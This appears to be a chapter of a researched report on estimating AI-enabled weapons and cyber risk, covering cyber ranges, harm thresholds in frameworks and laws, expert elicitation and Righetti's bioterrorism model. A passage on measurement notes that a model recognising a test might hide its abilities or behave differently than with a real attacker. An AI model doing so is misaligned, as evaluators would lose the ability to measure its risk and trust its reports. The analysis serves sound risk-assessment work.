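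### What a network without defenders leaves out

AISI's published ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise models for actions that would set off an alarm, so an agent could try any approach at full speed. In a real company, security staff and software look for intruders and can disconnect a machine, cancel a stolen password or fix the weakness during the attack. An intruder therefore has to avoid attention, often by working slowly or giving up a promising route.

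Even a small chance of being caught at each step can greatly reduce an attacker's success rate. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried a 5% chance of a response that ended the attack, only about 19% of intruders would avoid such a response throughout. An agent that succeeds in 60% of attempts on the undefended range would then succeed in about 12%. The 5% figure is invented, and nobody has published a real one. The real figure would depend on the defenders and on whether the agent could learn to be harder to detect.

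The Last Ones also starts after the attacker has gained access to the network, so it doesn't test the break-in, which may be the hardest part of attacking a careful organisation.

Other features of the ranges make the agents look weaker than they might be in practice. On the ranges, agents work without human help, whereas the groups behind real campaigns direct their agents and supply stolen passwords. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens for each attempt on its ranges, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens could expect better results. A real attacker can also try many companies and needs only one of them to be careless.

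AISI called its results for the Astra models "a floor, not a ceiling". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a more cautious reading from Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The undefended network may be a fairly good model of companies that have no one monitoring their systems at night.

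### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

There is much less public evidence about the other weapons. Anthropic asked two experts in chemical weapons defence to test Mythos Preview, using scenarios with more than 3,000 casualties. Like the biologists, they found the model useful for bringing together published knowledge but weaker at judging what would work. Two experts' opinions can reveal a serious problem, but they can't rule one out or provide an estimate of uplift. Beam's multiple-choice questions test only knowledge.

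A chemical trial like the one by Hong and colleagues could in principle be run with harmless substances and similar techniques. It still would not test how hard it is to make and spread a large quantity of a chemical weapon.

Anthropic's weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, and the system card reports no radiological or nuclear trials. Governments may hold classified results. The most useful trials would measure how much AI helps an attacker get materials, but a realistic trial would be dangerous, and publishing the results could help an attacker.

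### Where the measurements go wrong

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is, because a model that declines a question scores the same as one that doesn't know the answer. Hong and colleagues avoided this by using models without safety classifiers, and Anthropic used a version trained without the usual restraint. These results show how much help an attacker could get after defeating the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards in place, but 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they needed. That is worrying for the developers, though these self-reports don't show whether the information was correct.

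People may also fail to use a model well. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, even though a picture of a failed experiment might have helped. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat the novices they were supposed to help. When participants use a model poorly, a trial underestimates what a skilled user could achieve. Poor use may not fully explain the laboratory trial's results, since participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

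Tests also become too easy. Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on a set of virology questions with images, where experts average 0.221. Anthropic left out tests on which the older Opus 4.5 had already reached the top, and admits that it now relies more on subjective judgement. On a task in designing genetic sequences, it compared the model with 57 people from the US job market. Mythos Preview beat at least three-quarters of them on average, but not the best one. A test that compares models with outstanding people stays useful for longer than one that compares them only with the average expert, but models will eventually reach the top of that scale too.

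A model that recognises a test might hide its abilities or behave more cautiously than it would for a real attacker. It might also take risks in a simulation that it would avoid elsewhere, a possibility AISI raised about GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic says that late in its testing of Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and trust the model's written reasoning too much. The company tests several versions of a model and reports the highest score, which reduces the risk of relying on one weak version but wouldn't help if every version held back.

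Trials with human participants are often out of date by the time they are published. Four leading models came out during Active Site's eight-week trial. Active Site published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview seven weeks later. By September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the model had stronger cyber abilities than any of the company's earlier models. The trial did not test current models, so its 1.42 estimate may not apply to them.

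METR says that money isn't the main obstacle to more frequent trials. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to some biology benchmarks, but it occupied four people for more than a year. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to check new models in between. It also wants trials with teams of experts, who could do more harm than novices, though experts are harder to recruit and their success is harder to define. Waiting for the next trial makes sense only if the developer can tighten its safeguards when the results are bad, so the developer of an open-weight model would need the results before release.

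## How is the consequence of an attack measured?

Trials can show how much AI changes an attacker's chance of success, but the risk also depends on how much harm a successful attack causes. Analysts usually measure harm in deaths, injuries, financial cost and the loss of essential services such as electricity or hospital care.

Each unit of measurement leaves out some of the harm. A death toll of about a dozen for the 1995 Tokyo subway attack omits the roughly 50 people who were severely injured and the nearly 1,000 who had temporary eye problems. Officials estimated that the WannaCry ransomware attack on English hospitals in 2017 led to 19,000 cancelled appointments and cost £92 million, but neither figure shows how many patients became sicker while they waited.

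Lost services are the hardest to add up. A power cut that affects 200,000 people for six hours and one that affects 50,000 people for a full day both come to 1.2 million person-hours. The second probably does more harm, because a day is long enough for food to spoil and for the batteries in medical equipment to run out.

### Converting lives into money

To compare an epidemic with a cyber attack, an analyst needs a common unit, which is usually money. Economists convert deaths into dollars using the "value of a statistical life", which they infer from what people pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

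Righetti equates 12,000 expected deaths a year from bioterrorism with about $100 billion, or $8.3 million per death. That figure includes some of the wider economic damage an epidemic does. His main results count only deaths, not illness, lost schooling or economic losses.

Converting deaths into money has two well-known weaknesses. Poorer people pay less for safety, so the same epidemic can look cheaper in a poor country. And the amount people pay to avoid a small personal risk reveals little about the value of preventing a million deaths at once, when hospitals and governments might stop working. An analyst should therefore report deaths and money separately, and state the conversion rate whenever a decision requires a single total.

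### What counts as severe harm

Most official definitions set one threshold for harm to people and another for financial loss, and an attack that reaches either is severe enough to qualify. Separate thresholds avoid the need to state explicitly how much financial loss is equivalent to a given amount of human harm.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets very high thresholds for harm so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI says its safeguards also address lesser harms. An earlier version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, gave a similar figure for economic damage but referred only to "many individuals" for deaths. The current definition may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was still applying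 the framework on 1 September, when it announced its assessment of Astra.

OpenAI has a second, much lower definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with new laws, including California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same definition. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

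The EU relies less on numbers. Its AI Act defines "systemic risk" partly by negative effects on public health, safety and public security, according to a passage quoted by Emergo by UL, a regulatory consultancy. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers that sign it to set and justify their own risk tiers. The table's entry for the UK's National Risk Register, which covers risks ranging from floods to terrorism, uses the Frontier Model Forum's summary of the highest level.

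| Text | People | Money | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not specified |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Yes |
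| New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | As in California, excluding falls in the value of shares | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer sets its own tiers | Developer sets its own tiers | Not specified |
| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds | Yes |

The thresholds reflect political and practical judgement. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and legislators later halved it. The Frontier Model Forum found no standard figure across the industry.

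OpenAI's two definitions differ more in their thresholds for financial damage than in those for people harmed. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is 40 times that of the company's governance framework for people harmed and 200 times for financial damage. Cyber attacks mostly cause financial damage, so they are especially unlikely to qualify as severe under the Preparedness Framework.

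Whether a threshold counts injuries also matters. An attack like the one in Tokyo, with about a dozen deaths and 50 severe injuries, would exceed the casualty thresholds in California and New York but none of the others in the table. OpenAI could still decide to count such an attack as severe harm, because the governance framework gives "greater than 50 fatalities" only as an example.

An attack must meet more than a size threshold to fall within the state laws. The AI model must also have provided expert-level help with a CBRN weapon or, in a cyber attack, acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". People approved the main steps of GTG-1002 and directed the Vapor Panda campaign, so similar campaigns would probably fall outside the cyber clause however much damage they did. The single-incident rule also excludes harm that builds up gradually. Ten thousand separate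 thefts of $1 million each would cost $10 billion, but none would come close to the threshold.

A definition based on deaths and dollars can also miss the loss of services, which EU rules on serious incidents treat as a separate harm. According to the law firm BCLP, developers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. FEMA, the US emergency agency, defines a catastrophe more broadly, to include severe effects on national morale and government functions, neither of which has an obvious unit of measurement.

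### Why the average can mislead

If nine out of ten epidemics kill 20,000 people each and the tenth kills 10 million, the average is about 1 million deaths. None of the ten epidemics has a death toll close to that average.

Suppose an analyst has records of only five epidemics, drawn at random from a long history with the same proportions. There is a 59% chance that none of the five is large, in which case the analyst would estimate the average as 20,000, even with perfect records.

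Real epidemics show a similar pattern. Righetti compared several estimates of the average death toll of an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people, and most were between 1 million and 4.5 million. When he excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million, the range dropped to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Much of the average therefore depends on events that are extremely rare and may never have happened in the form the analyst imagines.

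The common shortcut of leaving out highly unlikely scenarios is therefore risky. The UK register assesses a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which excludes highly unlikely variations. This gives emergency planners something specific to prepare for, but an analyst who used the same rule to estimate expected deaths from epidemics could discard more than half of the total.

### Expected harm or the worst case?

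The table compares two invented scenarios with the same expected number of deaths. It assumes that each attack happens at most once a year.

| | Chemical attack | Engineered epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one in 50 years | 99.5% | 0.05% |
| Yearly chance of more than 50 deaths | 10% | 0.001% |
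| Yearly chance of more than 1,000 deaths | 0 | 0.001% |

If a government had to choose between two equally expensive safeguards, each of which halves the chance of one attack, either would save an expected five lives a year. The safeguard against the chemical attack would almost certainly save someone within 50 years, but the other would almost certainly save nobody in that time. The comparison also depends on the severity threshold. The chemical attack is 10,000 times as likely as the other attack to kill at least 50 people, but a threshold of 1,000 deaths excludes it from the analysis.

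The main argument for judging by expected deaths is that it gives every life the same weight. A government makes thousands of safety decisions, and if its estimates are sound, choosing the option with the lowest expected deaths each time should save the most people overall. This approach also keeps the government from shifting money from ordinary dangers to a frightening but nearly impossible one.

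That argument is weaker for a catastrophe that might happen once or never, because there may be no long run in which good and bad luck balance out. The result also depends heavily on the probability of the attack, which is the number analysts know least about. If the annual chance of the epidemic is 1 in 10,000, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, and if it is 1 in a million, the expected toll is one. Either estimate could be consistent with a century without such an attack.

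People who focus on the worst case can act without settling that dispute. They also point out that some losses are irreversible, and that a million deaths in one year can do more damage than the same number spread over centuries. The EU code moves towards this approach by recognising the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment.

A defender of expected harm can reply that the analyst has measured the harm badly. If a million deaths would also cause a health service to collapse, the analyst should add the deaths from that collapse and recalculate the expected harm. This answers part of the objection. The remaining disagreement is about values, since some people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe even after counting all its effects.

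Worst cases are hard to use in practice because an analyst can always imagine something worse. A rule that ignores probability treats a 1 in 1,000 chance the same as a 1 in a billion chance and could justify withholding almost any useful AI system.

The best approach is to report both the expected harm and the chance of exceeding several fixed levels, such as 50, 1,000 and 1 million deaths. This is a short version of Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. The people responsible still have to choose how much extra weight to give a catastrophe, but reporting both measures lets them see that they are making that choice.

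### What does a stolen secret cost?

These methods work poorly for espionage, because the victim keeps the original and the damage may take years to appear. Even then, the victim often can't tell whether the theft caused the loss.

In 2015, the US government discovered that intruders had copied background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. It initially agreed to pay $133 million to protect the victims against identity theft, or about $6 each. But the more serious danger was to intelligence work. *The Washington Post* reported that the CIA withdrew officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution, because China might identify them by checking which embassy staff were missing from the stolen records. The $133 million doesn't account for the intelligence those officers could no longer gather.

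Other monetary estimates have similar problems. It is easy to find out what a company spent developing a stolen design, but the thief may be unable to use the design. The factory at Stepnogorsk struggled for years even with full documents and samples. Conversely, a document that cost almost nothing to write, such as a list of informants, can be worth a great deal to an enemy.

The state laws in the table include intangible property, so a stolen design could count. But they require "damage to, or loss of" property, and it is unclear how a court would value a design that the owner still has but no longer has exclusively. New York's law also excludes any fall in the victim's share price, one of the few signs of such a loss that outsiders can see.

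Governments often grade secrets by the damage their disclosure could do. US classification rules have three levels: "damage", "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. After a theft, analysts can add details that a single grade leaves out.

| Question | Less serious | More serious |
|---|---|---|
| Can the victim replace what was stolen? | A password | Fingerprints |
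| How long will it stay valuable? | A position for next week's talks | The design of a submarine with 30 years of service ahead |
| Can the thief use it? | Plans that require unfamiliar manufacturing skills | A list of informants |
| Does the intruder still have access? | The victim has closed every known way in | Nobody knows |

Such grades are rough, and analysts can't add them together. If ten thefts each cause "serious damage", analysts can't tell from the grades how much damage they cause in total, and agents may make such repeated theft more common. The people who assign the grades may also work for the organisation that lost the secrets and have reasons to play down the loss.

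The analyst must also state whose loss they are measuring. When one country copies another's research, part of the victim's loss is the thief's gain, and the world as a whole could even benefit. Some spying may also make war less likely by reassuring a nervous government about its rival's plans. A national security agency can reasonably measure only its own country's loss, but an AI developer with customers in many countries has to explain its choice of whose losses to count.

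### From spying to sabotage

An intruder who can read files can often delete them too, and one who has reached the controls of a power station may be able to shut it down. In December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. They had spent months inside the electricity companies' networks, stealing logins and learning how the operators worked, so an analyst who examined the intrusion that autumn would have seen only spying.

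In February 2024, US agencies and their allies warned of the same danger on a larger scale. They reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had kept access to some organisations' networks for at least five years. The group's targets didn't fit ordinary espionage, and the agencies judged that it was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis or war.

The consequence of an espionage scenario should include the possible later use of the access. Suppose a spy keeps control of a power company's network for five years, and each year there is a 1% chance of a conflict in which the spy's government would use that control to cause a $20 billion blackout. The chance of sabotage over the five years is 4.9%, so the expected loss is about $980 million. Removing the intruder might cost only $5 million, and counting only this amount would leave out nearly all of the expected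 harm.

Agents could raise the worst-case loss by more than these separate calculations suggest, because they help one group break into many organisations. If the same spies controlled 20 such companies, they would probably use all that access in the same conflict. If the losses simply added up, there would be a 4.9% chance of losing $400 billion, enough to meet even the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. An analyst who assessed each company separately would find 20 espionage cases, each with a possible loss of at most $20 billion.

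## How is the likelihood of a rare mass-casualty attack estimated?

Past epidemics give analysts some idea of how many people a deliberate one might kill. Analysts have much less evidence of how likely such an attack is, because there are almost no past attacks to count and no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic. Righetti cites a review that found nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019, five of them from contaminated letters sent in the United States in 2001.

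Fifty years without a mass-casualty attack make a yearly chance of 5% doubtful, but they barely help distinguish a chance of 0.5% from one of 0.005%.

Analysts lack a record of mass-casualty attacks to work from, so they look at similar events, break the attack into steps, and ask experts for probabilities. Righetti uses all three methods to estimate the risk that a lone attacker, or a group of up to five, makes a known virus and starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people.

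### Similar events

A reference class is a group of past events similar enough to the one in question that their frequency can be used to estimate its likelihood. Righetti needed one to estimate the chance that an attacker who can make a virus also manages the practical side, such as getting supplies and staying hidden. He found several possible reference classes, which gave different estimates.

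| Past events | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Plots against US presidents since the Second World War (success means at least injuring the target) | 2 of 32, or 6% |
| Lone actors who tried to get a biological weapon | 10 of 48, or 21% |
| All recorded terrorist attempts to get a CBRN weapon | 263 of 581, or 45% |
| Sophisticated, high-value heists | 18 of 23, or 78% |

Righetti treats 6% as too low, because presidents have unusually good protection, and 78% as too high, because professional thieves have more resources than a lone attacker. That still leaves a wide range, and an analyst who looked at only one row could defend almost any estimate, depending on which row it was.

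The records also have gaps. Police may stop a plot without announcing it, and people who give up early go unnoticed. For one poison, public US records show about 0.3 incidents a year this century, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Terrorism comes in waves, too. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, so a long-run average may not describe any single year well.

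### Breaking the attack into steps

Nobody has data on how often lone attackers start epidemics, so analysts decompose the question into smaller ones, estimate each part separately and multiply the results. Some of these parts have published data, such as university figures on how many people earn biology degrees.

Errors multiply too. If an analyst overestimates each of six factors by a factor of two, the final answer is 64 times too high.

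The steps aren't independent, because someone who succeeds in the laboratory is also more likely to complete the practical steps. After reviewers pointed this out, Righetti raised his estimate for the practical steps. Multiplying the success rates of average people at each step would have underestimated the likelihood of the whole attack.

### Asking experts

Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect probability estimates, and the uncertainty around them, from people who know the subject. Righetti used it to check his own estimates. In March and April 2025, he recruited six specialists in biology, terrorism or risk, and five "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. He advised them to spend about five hours on the task and paid each specialist $1,000 and each superforecaster $400.

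The reviewers read a draft of his reasoning and gave a low and a high value (5th and 95th percentiles) for every number in the model. They saw a 5% chance that the true value was below the low one and a 5% chance that it was above the high one. An online version of the model then calculated the result their answers implied. They could give a final estimate that differed from this result, and could revise their answers again after reading a summary of the group's estimates and reasons.

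Showing reviewers the author's estimates gives them more to work with, but it may also pull their answers towards his. Righetti acknowledges this trade-off.

The estimate also depends on how an analyst combines the experts' answers. If five experts put the yearly risk at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median, or middle answer, is 0.3%, while the average is about 2.3%. Righetti reports medians, which prevent one extreme answer from deciding the result but ignore how high the highest answer is.

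### Six numbers multiplied together

Righetti's formula for the expected number of deaths in a year is:

Expected deaths = A × L × O × R × E × D

He makes separate estimates for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. The table gives his central values, assuming no further help from AI.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
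|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with the money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| O: share of those who would also succeed in practice | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R: attempts per million capable people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| E: chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D: deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

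Righetti estimates *A*, the number of actors, by scaling US graduation figures up to the whole world and then subtracting people who couldn't afford the equipment.

*L*, the laboratory success rate, allows for people who give up. In a forecasting survey that Righetti used, the median answers implied that a science graduate would have a 0.8% chance of success after three months and a 7% chance after a year. Few people would keep trying for a year, but those few account for most of the expected successes.

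*O* is the operational success rate. Righetti's model chapter defines and uses it as the share who succeed, but his summary tables label the row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". A reader who took that label literally would subtract the figures from 100% and get the wrong answer.

*R*, the radicalisation rate, is the chance that a capable person spends at least a month in a given year trying to cause an epidemic. It has the weakest evidence. Past cases involving CBRN weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates, and comparisons with other rare violence suggested 0.1. Righetti chose 0.03, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3. He gave biology PhDs a higher rate because they know more about what is possible and have a better chance of success.

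*E*, escalation, is the product of a 40% chance that known designs could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one of them and an 80% chance that it then spreads. This comes to 16%, which Righetti rounds to 20%. *D*, the damage, is estimated from the death tolls of natural epidemics.

For biology PhDs, A × L × O gives about 20,000 people who could carry out the attack. At 0.3 attempts per million people per year, the yearly chance of an attempt is about 0.6%. One release in five becomes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.12%. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the expected toll is roughly 3,000 deaths a year.

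### What the model finds

Righetti then supposes that AI crosses two of his thresholds, those for laboratory coaching and operational planning, and that nobody adds safeguards. The table shows the medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Without this help | With this help |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
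| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

If AI could also help discover new viruses, Righetti's figure would rise to about 52,000 expected deaths a year, mainly because he assumes the epidemics would be deadlier.

Much of the uncertainty affects the estimates with and without AI equally, so the overlap between their ranges doesn't mean that AI might make no difference in the model. If ten times as many people want to start an epidemic as Righetti thinks, both risks are ten times as high, and AI still multiplies the risk by about seven.

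Multiplying the central values for all three groups gives a yearly chance of about 0.16%, close to the published 0.15%. But it gives about 4,000 expected deaths a year, twice the published figure, and about 28,000 in the AI scenario, where the published figure is 14,000. Each published figure is the median of 100,000 simulation runs, and each run multiplied together one value picked from each parameter's range.

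The two methods differ most for deaths because a few very large epidemics raise the average. Righetti's range for *D* runs from 100,000 to 10 million. If the values follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of high values, the median is about 1 million and the average about 2.7 million. The table of parameters uses a figure close to the average, while the simulation's median run has a much smaller epidemic.

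The published "expected deaths" are therefore medians, but a government that wants to minimise deaths on average needs the mean. If the simulated results are also roughly log-normal, their published ranges imply means about four times the medians, or around 8,000 deaths a year without this help from AI and more than 50,000 with it.

### How much depends on the laboratory trial?

At the threshold for laboratory coaching, a rise of ten percentage points in a trial, *L* for science graduates increases from 1% to 11%. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the success rate of biology PhDs, raise that of everyone else tenfold, and double the number of attempts by people without a biology PhD, since more of them may try if the project is easier. Adding these changes one at a time, using his central values, shows how much each contributes.

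| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No further help from AI | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| The other two groups also get better at laboratory work | 0.69% |
| Attempts double among people without a biology PhD | 1.14% |

About a third of the increase comes from the result that a trial could measure. Nearly half comes from the last assumption, that AI makes more people want to try, which no laboratory trial can test. Operational planning adds nothing, because Righetti leaves *O* unchanged. He reasons that AI would improve people's plans but that the people who now reach this stage would be less capable on average, so the two effects roughly cancel out.

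Current evidence doesn't show that AI has crossed the threshold. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, slightly fewer novices completed the core tasks with AI than without it, which would rarely happen if AI raised the completion rate by ten percentage points. A standard 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from about ten points worse to seven points better. For mid-2025 models, Righetti's estimate assuming no further help is therefore a better guide than his 1.0% estimate.

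It may not be for newer models, and the eight-week trial was also shorter and less complete than the one his threshold describes.

### A survey of 68 people

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a broader survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then gave new estimates for 13 hypothetical situations in which AI had reached a certain ability by early 2026.

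The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of how to troubleshoot experiments. Some other AI abilities raised it by a similar amount. The superforecasters gave similar answers. The experts also thought safeguards could undo most of the increase.

These figures resemble Righetti's but estimate a different risk, because the survey counted only larger epidemics and didn't limit the cause to lone attackers. The survey also isn't independent support for his model, because he used its answers when choosing several of his parameters and recruited his five superforecasters from its participants.

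Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey results then implied a risk of 1.5%.

But when the Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed 77 people in connection with the laboratory trial, their median estimate of the chance of a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The second group included different people, which may explain part of the gap. The first group may also have imagined a world in which AI was better at everything, not just at one test. An estimate that assumes a certain test result reflects what people associate with that result, so analysts shouldn't treat it as the amount of risk the result adds.

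The middle half of the answers in the second survey ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Sixty-five people answered again after learning that AI had not helped novices finish the core tasks. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 made no change. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The institute also asked forecasters how a more alarming trial result would change their estimates. If 25% of novices succeeded in the laboratory with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of the risk would rise by 0.4 percentage points to 0.7%. The calculation from Righetti's central values adds about 0.3 points for a ten-point gain in success rate, half the gain in this scenario. The forecasters therefore seem to think that laboratory skill matters somewhat less than his model implies, although the two estimates cover different kinds of outbreak.

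Specialist knowledge didn't guarantee good forecasts. The median virologist expected 40% of the novices with AI to succeed, the median superforecaster expected 16%, and biosecurity experts fell in between. The groups were small, so the ranking could be partly luck. But virologists may underestimate how hard their work is for a beginner, which is a good reason to include forecasters from outside the field.

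### Two answers about nuclear terrorism

A much older, disputed estimate concerns nuclear terrorism. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) used one plausible set of values to calculate a 29% chance of an attack within a decade, with an expected loss of $1.17 trillion. The weapons policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) gives the yearly figure as just over 3%.

The political scientist John Mueller reached the opposite conclusion in 2009. He counted 20 obstacles between a terrorist group and a nuclear explosion. Even if the group had a 50% chance of overcoming each one, its chance of overcoming all of them would be about one in a million.

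Righetti cites Bunn and Mueller as experts who reach vastly different conclusions even with similar models. According to BASIC's *The P[b(j)] of Proliferation*, Bunn's example assumed two capable groups, each with a 30% chance of trying to get a weapon or the material for one in a given year. That makes six attempts a decade, so his 29% estimate implies that about one attempt in 18 ends in an attack. With the same six attempts, Mueller's odds give about a six-in-a-million chance of an attack, nearly 50,000 times lower than Bunn's estimate.

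Mueller's result is extremely sensitive to the chance of success at each step. Raising that chance from 50% to 87% for each of his 20 obstacles would give roughly Bunn's success rate. Nobody has measured either percentage. Mueller's calculation also treats the obstacles as independent, but a group that has overcome 15 of them is probably unusually capable and so more likely to overcome the rest.

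No terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon in the 20 years since Bunn's article, but that doesn't settle the dispute either, because even at Bunn's 29% a decade there was about a 50% chance of no attack. Someone who initially thought Bunn and Mueller equally likely to be right should now give Bunn about a one in three chance. Righetti cites JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, on the same problem in biology, where comparing forecasts of such rare events with the historical record reveals little about how good the forecasts are.

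Surveying more experts didn't produce agreement. CBS News reported a 2005 survey of 85 national security experts whose average estimate of the probability of a nuclear attack within ten years was 29.2%, almost the same as Bunn's result. But only 60% of them gave an answer between 10% and 50%, and Bunn noted that informed observers had put the risk of nuclear terrorism at anywhere from 1% to 50%. An average of 29.2% hides that spread and is more precise than the estimates justify.

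### Why use numbers at all?

Bunn accepted that no model could remove these uncertainties, but argued that a model makes the assumptions explicit and helps compare policies. His dispute with Mueller supports the first claim. Two people who call nuclear terrorism "a serious danger" and "very unlikely" can argue without finding out where they differ. Comparing numerical estimates can show them that most of the gap comes from the chance that an attempt succeeds, even if they agree on the number of attempts. They could then look for evidence about how smugglers, guards and engineers perform.

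Righetti's reviewers disagreed so strongly that some of their ranges for the same quantity didn't overlap. They were also more uncertain about questions further removed from the laboratory. The median range covered a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, about 100 for the chance of an epidemic and about 1,000 for expected deaths. New trials can narrow the range for the number of capable people. Righetti suggests that governments may have private information that could help estimate how many people would attempt an attack.

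A developer that releases a model without estimating the likelihood of an attack is still implicitly judging that the risk is low enough, but outsiders can't see what the developer assumed.

Some decisions also need only a rough estimate. Bunn told CBS News that even a 1% chance of a nuclear attack over ten years would be "a huge risk". A safeguard that is worthwhile at 1% is also worthwhile at 29%, so the two sides could agree on it without settling the probability. If one estimate is as low as six in a million, they might not agree, and the policy would then depend on which estimate is accepted.

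A review of past forecasts, published by the US research laboratory Johns Hopkins APL in 2024, quotes an analysis that recommends looking in such cases for insights that are "general and not very sensitive to particular parameter values". One such insight from Righetti's model is that expected deaths are much higher when ability and intent both increase than when only one does. If 10% of science graduates could make a virus but no more of them wanted to, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one capable graduate in a million tried each year but skills didn't improve, the figure would stay below 33,000. With both changes, it would exceed 100,000. These totals may be badly wrong, but any model that multiplies ability by intent will show the same pattern. A developer that tests only what its AI model can teach should therefore also watch for signs that more people want to use it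 for an attack.

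## How is the likelihood of a cyber attack estimated when attackers adapt?

Ransomware gangs attack thousands of organisations every year, so analysts of cyber crime can start from records of past attacks. But many attacks go unrecorded, and attackers may have changed their methods since.

Murray and colleagues found that data on attacks was incomplete and inconsistent when they built SaferAI's nine cyber risk models. Criminals publish little except their successes, and victims may hide an attack to protect their reputation or never notice it. Sources also count different things. One count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 would mean about 450 a day for each of the roughly 3,000 people involved in ransomware crime. That figure probably includes every automated scan and deceptive email.

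Attackers and defenders also react to each other. In 2022, ransomware gangs spent an average of 4.5 days inside a network before striking. A year later the average was less than 24 hours, probably because defenders had become better at spotting the early signs. After police disrupted LockBit, a leading ransomware business, in February 2024, the number of groups listing victims rose from 43 to 68. An estimate of next year's attacks therefore includes a guess about how both sides will behave.

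### Actors, attempts, success and damage

SaferAI's model, published in December 2025, gives each scenario an expected yearly loss in US dollars:

Expected loss = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, the researchers went through the 14 tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and kept those whose failure would end the attack. An attacker has to succeed at every one, so the overall chance follows from the product rule:

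P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given". The third term, for example, is the chance that step 3 works for an attacker who has already completed steps 1 and 2.

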